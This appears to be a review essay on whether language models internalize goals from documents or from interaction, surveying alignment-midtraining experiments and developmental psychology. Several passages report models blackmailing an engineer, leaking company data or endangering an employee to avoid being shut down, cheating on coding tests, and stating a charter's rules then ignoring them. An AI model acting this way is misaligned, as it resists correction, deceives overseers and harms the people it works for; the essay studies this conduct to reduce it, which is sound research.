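Someone who values affordability and someone who values American things would be about equally likely to choose cream cheese over Brie. That choice is therefore little evidence for one value over the other, and the documents determine which one the model learns. Similarly, a hundred conversations in which an assistant advises people to wipe the hob would fit both concern for the next cook and wanting to get a rental deposit back. Documents the model read beforehand could determine which of these it applies to the recycling.

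Li and colleagues then ran a test closer to action, in which a model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by, for example, leaking company information or endangering an employee. Their spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were short and didn't involve an agent using tools.

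Training on documents and examples together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3, both 32-billion-parameter models. Li and colleagues report that neither documents nor examples alone came close, which slightly overstates the gap for Qwen3. Examples that included written reasoning lowered its rate to 14% without any documents, though they lowered Qwen2.5's only to 48%. When the researchers used as many as 80,000 examples, examples with reasoning alone caught up with the combined training on Qwen3, and both brought the rate close to zero. The documents made learning from examples far more efficient, but may not have been necessary.

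The order of training also differed between the two experiments. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a member of the team explained that a model normally trains on the documents before it learns to be an assistant, as in the cheese experiment. For the email test, the team used models already trained as assistants, to find out whether the method could improve finished models. The email results therefore show that reading can help change an existing assistant's behaviour, but they do not show that reading can form an assistant from scratch.

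In a further experiment, Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One just stated the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one added more detailed rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the reasons. This suggests that text is better at passing on a goal when it includes the reasons for that goal. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour overall, however, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations always work better than detail.

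### Far from the documents

Tice and colleagues had no agentic tests and used no reinforcement learning. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) added both in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. They made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and gave the third no documents at this stage. All three then had example-based training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

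The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, though the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. The order mostly disappeared in seven chat-based tests of behaviors such as deceiving users and giving harmful advice. The version that had read about good AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, but the version that had read about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the version that had read neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more salient to the model, however the AIs in the documents behaved.

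In the agentic tests, the model could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems it couldn't solve honestly. The three versions of the model did not differ significantly on average across these tests. Outside the multiple-choice questions, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents the model had read. OpenAI presented these as early negative results for one kind of document, and noted that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

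Two months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with different documents. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's equivalent of a Model Spec) and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, then gave them a modest amount of ordinary chat training. In a scenario where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the best mixture cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations.

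Kutasov and colleagues also found that the effect survived reinforcement learning, with the models that had read the documents staying ahead throughout. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, which have little to do with whether an AI should blackmail anyone. The two results are compatible if later training preserves the effect of earlier reading when it rewards similar behaviour, and overrides it when it rewards something else.

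Their work with example conversations supports the point about reasons. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma also reduced it to about 3%, although the assistant had no temptation of its own to resist.

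In a third case, reported in an informal research update from Google DeepMind, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents such as blog posts, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. They also trained it on example conversations in which it displays those traits. They deliberately made their four tests unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried over many turns to get it to endorse a delusion. In another, an auditor had five turns to provoke it into acting against one of the traits.

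The examples improved results on all four tests. The documents improved most of them, often adding to the gain from the examples. But the documents were hard to get right, and for weeks they brought no benefit and often damaged the model's general abilities. McDougall and colleagues suspect that a model trained on too many documents in which a situation calls for a trait may learn to display that trait all the time. Something similar happened with an early set of example conversations in which an assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. After training on them, the model started asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

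### Contrary examples

A goal learned by reading may have to survive experiences that conflict with it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues published the most thorough test of this, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, in September 2026. They used models with up to about 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of documents, and invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. Some models read about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules, and others about dispatchers who maximize profit.

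All the models then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the models learned from the examples. When the two motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that went against the documents. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, although it had read 190 million tokens of charter documents and the contrary examples totaled fewer than 100,000 tokens. The model that had read about profit went from choosing profit 92% of the time to 46%. Models that had seen the contrary examples also became more sensitive to cost, and followed the charter less as doing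 so became more expensive.

This is less surprising than the percentages suggest, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives and gave no reason to prefer either. Every example that did distinguish between them favoured profit. Suppose the documents had made the charter a million times more probable than profit as the dispatcher's motive, and each contrary example was ten times more probable if the dispatcher wanted profit. By Bayes' rule, six contrary examples would make the two motives equally probable. A person would probably also revise their view of a household if they had read a thousand pages about how considerate it was, then moved in and found a pan left in the sink every evening the landlord wasn't due.

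But someone can revise their view of what a household does without giving up their own goal. A committed housemate might notice that nobody else cleans and carry on cleaning. The model's own behaviour, by contrast, changed when the examples changed. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture with equal numbers of examples for each motive, and the effect of the documents still weakened.

In their second test, the examples did show the charter being followed, but they covered only five of its seven rules. Reading about the charter raised the rate at which the largest model followed the other two rules from 19% to 53%, but a 27-billion-parameter model's rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains were even smaller when the researchers replaced documents that showed AIs following these two rules with general descriptions of AIs that follow them. So part of the apparent benefit of reading comes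 from examples embedded in the documents.

Baines and colleagues then trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead of example decisions. Every rewarded choice again fitted both motives. Reading about the charter had increased charter-following by 34% with example decisions, but the increase was only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. Both the model that had read about the charter and the one that hadn't came to favour profit, perhaps because comparing prices is simpler than checking seven rules. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than those described in public.

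Smaller experiments also raise doubts about how long the effects last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on example conversations with similar content. The comparison favoured the documents because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the conversations. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, although the paper's list of contributions describes the gains as surviving later fine-tuning.

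Documents also failed to change what a model learned from cheating. Models that learn to earn rewards by cheating on tasks sometimes start to misbehave much more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether reading could prevent this by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents. These framed such cheating as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. If the cheese result applied here, learning to cheat should not have led to wider misbehaviour, but it did. Tice and colleagues also report that their documents did not prevent bad behaviour from spreading in a similar way after narrow training.

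### Why the results differ

The table compares the six main experiments. The last column describes the effect of the documents in the test that was least like them.

| Experiment | Documents | Training after reading | Effect far from the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs making high-stakes choices | Example conversations and preference pairs | Large, but the test was still close |
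| Li and colleagues | Discussion of a spec and its reasons | Example conversations that follow the spec | Large in combination with examples |
| OpenAI | Those of Tice and colleagues | Examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning | None on average in agentic tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories | Ordinary chats, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Large, and it survived reinforcement learning |
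| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing good traits | Example conversations that show the traits | Positive on most tests |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter, or the pursuit of profit | Example decisions or reinforcement learning | Partial, and easily reversed |

Model size probably explains little of the disagreement. Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity to contrary examples in models with 12 billion, 27 billion and about 110 billion parameters, although the documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model. The most favourable results came from both small models and commercial ones. OpenAI's model was larger and more capable than Tice and colleagues', but it was also trained with reinforcement learning, so comparing the two can't show that size weakened the effect.

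How closely the test resembles the documents explains more. OpenAI's experiment is the best evidence for this, because the same three models took every test, and the documents made a difference on the questions most similar to them but not in the agentic tests. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, though. In Li and colleagues' experiment, synthetic documents about a spec affected an email agent's behavior, despite having little in common with its task, and Kutasov and colleagues' stories reduced blackmail without mentioning it.

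Unlike OpenAI's documents, these more successful ones described a whole character or set of principles and gave reasons. Tice and colleagues' documents mostly described an AI's choice in a particular situation. This difference may explain why the effects of the more successful documents carried over further, but Tice and colleagues' documents also gave reasons, and their character-building stories did poorly. The type of document clearly matters, but nobody has yet shown which features are responsible.

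Differences in the training that followed reading explain much of the conflict between OpenAI's results and Li and colleagues'. OpenAI's models read the documents but then had no training on examples of good behaviour. Li and colleagues' experiment had a similar documents-only condition, which didn't work very well either. The Gemini results fit the same pattern, since the examples produced most of the effect and the documents often added to it. The main exception is the fall from 65% to 19% in Kutasov and colleagues' results, although their ordinary chat training may have included some examples of harmless behaviour.

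A better test would give one model several types of document, with and without examples, followed by reinforcement learning that either supports what the documents teach or is unrelated to it. No published experiment has varied all of these together. Until one does, the most plausible reading is that documents mainly affect what a model learns from later training. Their influence is greatest when that training is ambiguous and much weaker when it clearly rewards something else. These experiments used reinforcement learning mostly to see whether the effects of reading would survive it, so what a model can learn from responses to its own behaviour is a separate question.

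### What the tests measure

Some of these tests only measure whether a model can describe a goal. Google DeepMind asked Gemini questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the traits in the documents. Documents improved these scores much more than examples did, but the early versions that could recite the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation.

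Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between memory and behaviour. Among their experimental models, those that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and committed less blackmail. That suggests the models had done more than memorize the text. But some had read far more than others, and the extra reading could have improved memory and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so knowing Claude's values did not always mean speaking as an AI that shares them.

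Multiple-choice questions come a little closer to action, but the model gives up nothing by choosing an answer. A base model's choice amounts to a prediction about what an AI would do. Tice and colleagues describe their results as measuring "propensities rather than execution". The cheese experiment goes further in one respect, because the models applied a value to subjects that the examples hadn't covered, but they still only had to state preferences, without giving anything up for them.

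The email and blackmail tests come closer to showing what a model pursues, because the model has to notice the opportunity itself and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. But good behaviour in these tests can have causes unrelated to the model's goals. McDougall and colleagues found that training sometimes made Gemini forget how to use its tools, which could leave it unable to send a blackmail email. The tests also mostly check whether a model refrains from harm, which doesn't show that it is inclined to help. None of the experiments gave a model free time and a chance to be helpful, such as a messy kitchen, to see what it would do. Whether the changes these experiments did find amount to internalized goals depends on how well the changes hold up in new settings and under pressure.

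Descriptions of values are also a poor guide to how training changes behaviour. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time, measured how their adherence to other values changed, and tested whether similarity between the values predicted those changes. Similarity between written definitions correlated with the changes at only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for similarity between a model's internal states when it applied the values in particular situations.

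The ship experiment shows most clearly that a model can describe a goal without pursuing it. After the 164 contrary examples, the model that had read about the charter could still explain its rules and still claimed to prefer following rules over making a profit. In the version with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the ships, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the most profitable one anyway.

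## What does training through interaction add?

Several teams have studied what language models learn from responses to their own output rather than from documents. In their experiments, interaction made models better at using feedback, at adapting to individual users, and at a few language skills. None of the main experiments tested whether a model had adopted a goal from a community.

### Does post-training count as participation?

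Much of the human feedback used in post-training comes from fixed datasets. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that developers rely mostly on demonstrations and rankings that annotators produced outside natural conversation. A model trained to imitate example dialogues may process thousands of exchanges in which people correct an assistant, but those people are not responding to the model's own behavior.

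In reinforcement learning from human preferences, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. This second model then scores new answers from the model being trained. The raters have finished their work by then, so the score is only an estimate of what they would have preferred.

In two newer methods, a model learns from what a partner says. One uses the messages that users send after reading the model's answers, and the other uses comments on the model's attempts from a teacher, usually another model. The table compares all four methods on the five features of participation.

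| Feature | Imitating example dialogues | Reinforcement learning from human preferences | Learning from users' replies | Learning from a teacher's verbal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner acts | No | Yes, by writing answers | Yes in live use; no if the users were answering another model | Yes, by attempting a problem over several turns |
| The response depends on the act | No | Yes, as a predicted score | Yes in live use; no if the users were answering another model | Yes, the teacher comments on each attempt |
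| Scaffolding | No | No | Rarely: users want an answer and aren't there to teach | Partly: comments address the latest mistake, but no help fades |
| Both attend to the same situation | No | Barely: the scoring model reads the answer | Partly: both follow the conversation, but only the user knows what the answer is for | Partly: both work on the same problem |
| The partner holds the learner to account | No | No | Occasionally, when a user complains about an ignored instruction | No, the teacher corrects mistakes but expects no explanation |

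Post-training is therefore only partly participation, and how much depends on the method. Reinforcement learning from human preferences shares both features of living with a fridge that beeps, although human judgements determine when it beeps. The two newer methods are closer to living with a housemate, but neither normally involves a partner who will interact with the model again and remember what it did before.

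### Small models that learn from partners

A large model has read so much that it is hard to tell what interaction adds. Some researchers therefore use small models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears, often for a research competition called the BabyLM Challenge. Their experiments measure language skills, not goals or values.

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, first trained a model only on conversation, using 10 million words of recorded talk between children and caregivers. They then tested whether it could distinguish a child's real reply from a random one. It chose correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a baseline model trained on a broader mixture of text. But on a standard grammar test, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 56% and the baseline scored 72%. The baseline was also trained on much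 more text, so the grammar gap can't be attributed to dialogue alone.

The researchers then tried two kinds of further training. In one, the model learned from fixed pairs, each containing a real reply and a random one, and its accuracy at recognizing real replies rose to 68%. In the other, the model wrote its own replies and received rewards for them. The researchers tried four rewards, including similarity to a larger model's reply and a quality score from another model. All four lowered accuracy on the same test, to between 61% and 64%.

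Learning from fixed pairs is a form of learning from text, so the text route did better in this comparison. However, the pairs had the same format as the test, which gave it an advantage. Padovani and colleagues also call the project a pilot study. They did not search extensively for good training settings, and some of the interactive runs were unstable.

Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, used a more active teacher. A small model continued transcripts of telephone conversations, a larger model rewrote those continuations, and the small model learned to prefer the rewrites to its own. This gives the learner a better version of its own attempt, which a cookbook can't do. The best model scored 0.50 on a combined measure of how well its sentences connected, up from 0.43 before this training. Human judges found its dialogues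 grammatical and cohesive, but not concise, appropriate or coherent.

In a second experiment, the teacher's language rose through five levels of difficulty on a scale designed for language learners. A comparison run went through the levels in reverse. The two models' average scores on the standard benchmarks were nearly identical, at 30.727 and 30.728.

This is weak evidence against scaffolding, because the difficulty followed a fixed schedule regardless of what the student could do. Salhan and colleagues suggest that the first experiment worked better because it supplied continuing feedback. But the two experiments used different teachers, and according to the paper both trained the student on preference pairs, so other explanations are possible.

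The most favourable result for interaction comes from a storytelling study, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained a small model on 900 million words of text, including repetitions. The model then wrote about 331,000 stories, all from the same fairy-tale opening. A larger model scored each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and the reward combined these scores with a bonus for length.

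The model received only about one million words of input during this stage. Its accuracy at entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are and what has happened to them, rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. This improvement makes sense, since a story that contradicts its own earlier events will lose marks for coherence. The model's score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell by 0.7 percentage points, and most other scores barely changed.

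Mayer Martins and colleagues also report that one million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million extra words of reading. A model that had read 90 million words and then trained through interaction earned higher marks than one that had only read 500 million words. But the first model had been trained to score well with the same teacher that gave the marks. The one million words also exclude the roughly 20 million that this model wrote itself. The interactive stage took 20 hours of graphics processor time, while reading 900 million words took less than 10.

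The benefit of interaction also depended on how much text a model had already been trained on. A model first trained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but they were hardly better. The researchers estimate that a model needs somewhere between 20 million and 50 million words of text before it can benefit from feedback.

### Which responses teach what

Each teacher in these experiments responded in one way, whereas a real caregiver responds in many ways at once. Because no child could be given only one kind of response for years, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used small models instead. They first trained the models on caregivers' speech to children. They then used transcripts to build reward models that predicted how caregivers would react to a sentence, and trained the small models on one kind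 of reaction at a time.

The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability that a sentence the model produced was grammatical. The columns are for models first trained on one million or ten million words.

| Reaction rewarded | One million words | Ten million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence structure ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Showing understanding ("okay") rather than asking for clarification ("huh?") | +3.3 | +2.4 |
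| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Expressing warmth or delight | −3.8 | −3.1 |

In the second row, the benefit came from discouraging sentences that would probably prompt a request for clarification. Rewarding signs of understanding had no statistically significant effect on its own. The models also did no better at picking the grammatical sentence from a given pair, so they may have changed how they talk without learning new grammatical rules.

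Treating on-topic replies as approval can make a learner's grammar worse. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because caregivers often stay on topic while correcting a mistake. If a child says "me wash pan" and her father answers "yes, you're washing the pan", his reply is highly relevant, so a learner that takes relevance as approval will keep saying "me wash pan".

What a learner gets from a response therefore depends on what the partner is reacting to and how the learner interprets the reaction, as well as on contingency. Warmth didn't improve grammar learning in this experiment, but a learner can tell a lot about what people in the house value from a delighted "you cleaned the hob!" So the feedback that helps with cultural goals might be quite different from the feedback that helps with grammar, though this study measured only language.

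### Learning from what users say next

Larger models have millions of users as partners, and these users often react to what they have just read. Jin and colleagues classified user messages in a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while just over 1% expressed praise or satisfaction.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to learn directly from such messages without anyone scoring them. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer, made up of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, and o the user's reply. The method calculates the probability of each token in the answer twice, once as the model originally saw the request and once with the user's reply added as a hint. The difference between the two is

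A_i = log p(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log p(y_i | x, y_<i)

where y_<i stands for the tokens before y_i. Training then changes the model's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η Σ_i A_i ∇_θ log p(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here η sets the step size, ∇_θ gives the direction to move the parameters to make a token more probable, and A_i stays fixed during the step. The update raises the probability of tokens that look better in light of the reply and lowers the probability of those that look worse.

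Suppose a user asks for a note to put up in a shared kitchen, and the model writes "Hey, please wash your pans". The user replies, "Make it more formal." The model gave "Hey" a probability of 0.4 without the reply but gives it only 0.1 with the reply in context, so A is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. The probability of "pans" rises from 0.5 to 0.55, so its A is about 0.1. The update makes the model less likely to open such a note with "Hey" and hardly affects "pans". In a similar example involving an email, the researchers found large negative values for informal words. When the user changed the subject and asked for the answer to a sum, the values were close to zero.

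After enough updates, the model writes formally before anyone complains. This broadly resembles the development Vygotsky described. But the method depends heavily on what the model has already learned. Nobody tells it which words were too casual, so it has to work that out from earlier training on formality, which came mostly from text. The researchers likewise conclude that the method works best when the model can reliably infer what the user's reply implies.

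Their main experiment was less interactive than the method allows. It used 14,000 conversations between people and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, so the users were reacting to other models' answers. The learner was in much the same position as a child overhearing a conversation, but it still improved on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 37.9% to 46.1% for a smaller one, although the smaller one got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

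The replies seem to have produced these gains. When the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate the logged answers instead, its share of wins fell to 18.9%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the replies, because some of the logged answers came from older and weaker models. Still, it suggests that a model can learn from a reply correcting another model, provided it treats the reply as a correction.

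Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the live version with simulated users, each played by a language model with set preferences. One user liked concise, casual summaries that were easy for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's over 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and over 95% after 200. The trained model matched, and sometimes beat, a version given the user's preferences in its prompt. Interaction can therefore convey a preference at least as well as a description in the prompt, although the judge in this test was the same model that had played the user.

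The learned preferences were also easy to reverse. When the simulated user began to want detailed, professional summaries instead, the model soon changed its style. It could keep several preferences at once if they were compatible. These experiments are closer to teaching goals than the grammar experiments are, because the model learned what somebody wanted. But it learned how one user liked answers to be written, which is very different from an aim that a community shares. The researchers warn that users could exploit the same process to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

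Jin and colleagues instead had the model rewrite an unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also summarized each user's history as a short description of that person's preferences, so that the model could adapt to different people. In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed out where a solution had gone wrong without correcting it. Training on rewrites based on this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

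In the experiments with real users' messages, the researchers kept the messages but replaced the original assistant's answers with new ones from the Llama model they were training. A user might therefore be complaining about a mistake that the new answer doesn't contain. The researchers filtered out rewrites that scored worse than the answers they replaced, and found this filtering essential. They hope future systems will absorb social norms through interaction, but their tests covered personalization, following instructions and reasoning.

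### Learning to use a teacher

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) tried to teach language models the general ability to learn from others. A housemate with this ability will pick up the rules of any new house faster. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on children, who seem to learn how to learn from other people as well as learning particular things from them.

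Researchers at Google DeepMind turned 2,000 difficult mathematics problems into conversations between a student and a teacher. Only the teacher could see the correct answer. The student had up to four turns to solve the problem, and the teacher commented on each failed attempt. The researchers ran eight conversations for each problem and used reinforcement learning to make the student's behaviour in the more successful ones more likely. The teacher's comments helped the student within a conversation, but training changed the student's parameters based only on whether it reached a correct answer, and how soon.

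To test whether conversation made a difference, the researchers also trained a student to answer each problem in a single turn and allowed it to generate a comparable amount of text. The two students did about equally well on the first turn, but the one trained in conversation did increasingly better than the other as it received more comments. This held even in conversations of up to ten turns, longer than any in its training. Practice on mathematics also made it better at using feedback on code, and vice versa.

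Another test revealed mathematics problems one piece at a time, as people often do when they don't think to mention everything at once.

| Training | Whole problem given at once | Problem revealed in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Imitating its own successful conversations | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in conversation | 94.1% | 69.9% |

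Imitation produced more than half of the improvement on problems revealed in pieces. The model imitated a fixed set of conversations, but it had taken part in producing them, so this result doesn't fit clearly under learning from text or learning from interaction. On the original mathematics problems, reinforcement learning in conversation had a clearer advantage over imitation.

Conversational training alone led the student to ask questions only gradually, so the researchers added an earlier stage in which they replaced some of its wrong answers with useful questions that the model wrote after seeing the solution. The student then became over five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification when it received a problem in pieces, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

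During training, a copy of the student with access to the answer was nearly as effective a teacher as a stronger model. This shows that a teacher can give useful feedback by knowing something the student doesn't, without being more capable.

This is good evidence that participation adds something, because single-answer training with a similar budget did not produce the same skill. But it is a task skill. The student always had the goal of solving the problem, and a program could check whether it succeeded. An agent with this skill might ask whose pan is in the sink before moving it, and remember the answer for the rest of the conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would come to care about leaving the sink empty.

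### Is private reasoning internalized conversation?

Three of the researchers behind that experiment also contributed to a more ambitious proposal from Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) argue that good private reasoning is conversation that a learner has internalized. On this view, a model learns to question its own ideas by practising reaching agreement with partners who question them. They describe the result as an inner exchange in which the model proposes ideas, challenges them, and combines those that hold up.

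The quality of a model's reasoning would then depend on the quality of its past conversations. A model trained with a partner who agrees with everything would be poor at criticizing its own reasoning. Musat and colleagues recommend a "Socratic Obstacle", a partner that introduces ambiguity or doubt so that the learner has to explain and check its reasoning. They also want training to reward partners for repairing misunderstandings and reaching shared goals, since agents rewarded only for agreeing may confidently settle on a mistake.

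They propose a test that could refute the idea, in which one group of models would train on records of solitary step-by-step reasoning and another on records of several agents resolving a dispute. They would reject the hypothesis if the first group did as well as the second on unfamiliar tasks and the second was no better at resolving ambiguity. In a second test, agents that build an internal account of what they observe should learn from fewer examples than agents that learn directly from observations, at least when rewards are rare.

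If the second group did better in the first test, that would show that reading arguments helps, but not that a model has to take part in them, since both groups would learn from records. Testing the effect of taking part would require a third group whose partners respond to its own reasoning. The records would also need to lead to equal amounts of reasoning when the models are tested. Musat and colleagues acknowledge that models may do better only because inner dialogue gives them more computation before they answer. Some models can also reason through internal states that they never turn into words.

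Cook and colleagues' results provide a little evidence against the strong form of the proposal. If conversation turns into private reasoning, a student trained in conversation should do better when it works alone. But the conversational student did no better than the single-turn student on the first turn, before any feedback, and scored 94.1% against 94.4% when it received whole problems at once. The comparison was fairly well matched, though the experiment involved only one pass through 2,000 problems, and the original model had already read countless conversations.

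The paper's supporting evidence leaves the same gap. Musat and colleagues say that Coral, a 2025 framework, validates their core position because training on disagreements produced reasoning gains that were, at best, 29% higher than those from solitary reasoning. That result would support internalization only if the trained model also reasoned better alone. They also cite MIMIC, but it acquired its inner speech without any conversation.

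### From preferences to values

Musat and colleagues come closest to cultural goals in discussing what they call cultural learning. They cite 2025 work in which, by their account, agents acquire values through role-play and by helping others who have a reputation for helping. They also say that Vallinder and Hughes argue that groups of agents can develop cooperative norms that last for generations. Cook and colleagues describe the same research more cautiously, as a study of the conditions under which language models come to cooperate.

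Role-play is attractive for teaching cultural goals because the partners can disagree, complain and make up. But if one model writes every part, the complaints come from what it has already read about how people complain. A model playing five housemates could practise applying a rule about pans in many situations without ever learning an unwritten rule that real housemates could teach it by correcting it.

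An experiment on cultural goals could use existing methods. Two copies of a model would read the same house rules and then work in a simulated kitchen. The first would learn from people's replies to its own conduct, and the second from the same replies and a record of what the first had done. Both would then move to a different kitchen, where nobody comments on anything. If only the first copy cleaned up for the next person, the cause would be that people had replied to its own conduct. Kleine Buening and colleagues have already trained models on replies to their own answers and to other models' answers, but they tested these two methods on different tasks, and neither task involved doing anything for anyone else.

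## Does the route decide whether a goal is internalized?

Psychologists and AI researchers use "internalized" in at least three ways. Many people would say a model had internalized the goal of cleaning up for the next person if it did so in a kitchen where nobody comments, but that model could meet one standard while failing the others.

### Three meanings of the word

For Vygotsky, internalization means rebuilding a social process within a person. Zittoun and Gillespie (2015), in *Internalization*, quote his description of three changes: the child reconstructs an outward activity inwardly, a process between people becomes a process within one person, and signs such as words make the reconstruction possible. The four-year-old who took over her father's question about the plates went through all three. Read strictly, this definition requires the child to have taken part in a social exchange.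 A girl who found the same question in a picture book might clear the table just as reliably, but she would not have internalized the question in this sense, because it did not begin as an exchange between her and another person.

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, uses "internalized" to describe how fully a person has accepted a demand. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) distinguish four types of regulation. Under external regulation, a housemate cleans the hob to avoid a fine, and under introjected regulation, she cleans it to avoid feeling ashamed. Under identified regulation, she cleans it because she thinks the next cook should have a clean hob. Under integrated regulation, that belief also fits with her other values, such as hospitality. Someone watching her clean might not be able to tell which type applies.

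Machine-learning researchers often say that a model has internalized something when training has stored it in the model's weights, so it no longer has to appear in the prompt. A model that can recite the house rules when they aren't in the prompt has internalized them in this sense, just as it may have internalized the boiling point of water.

The different meanings of "internalized" are easy to confuse. Storing rules in a model's weights does not ensure that it will be motivated to follow them without a reminder. In the ship experiment, the model could quote the charter and then pick the most profitable ship. Similarly, an agent that produces the language other people once gave it has not necessarily made their goals its own. A girl who mutters "plates" because her father shouts has turned social speech into inner speech, but on Deci and Ryan's scale she may have got no further than introjection.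 The productive models in the Vygotskian proposals raise the same problem. Nor does the fact that a model never had a tutor show that its goals are only stored text.

"Autonomous" is just as ambiguous. In *Parental autonomy-supportive practices and toddlers' rule internalization*, Laurin and Joussemet (2017) point out that developmental psychologists call children's self-regulation autonomous when it happens without supervision. In self-determination theory, the word means acting willingly. A child who tidies up alone to avoid punishment is autonomous only in the developmental sense.

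Under the working definition, a goal is internalized if it guides an agent without prompting, in new settings and under pressure to act against it. This is closest to what developmental psychologists measure. The definition concerns behaviour and allows for any motive.

### What leads people to take over a demand

Pressure can get a child to obey without changing what the child wants. The textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* describes an experiment in which an adult forbade children to play with a particular toy, using either a mild or a harsh threat. None of the children played with it. Afterwards, the children who had heard the mild threat liked the toy less than they had at the start, and less than the children who had heard the harsh threat did.

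*Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (Freedman, 1965) tested whether such an effect would last. Children who had left a very attractive toy alone under a mild or severe threat got another chance to play with it several weeks later, without the threat. Those who had obeyed the mild threat were more likely to leave the toy alone again. The usual explanation is that a severe threat gives a child an obvious reason not to play, whereas a child who obeys a mild one has to find another reason, such as that the toy isn't much fun. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, notes that early researchers came to regard choice as necessary for this kind of attitude change.

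The threat was a short message that didn't depend on what the child did, so a sign on the toy might have worked too. The child needed a real chance to disobey, so the learner must be able to act, but it doesn't necessarily need a partner who responds. It is also unclear whether the children adopted the rule or just came to like the toy less. Children who only lost interest in that toy may well play with the next one they are told to leave alone.

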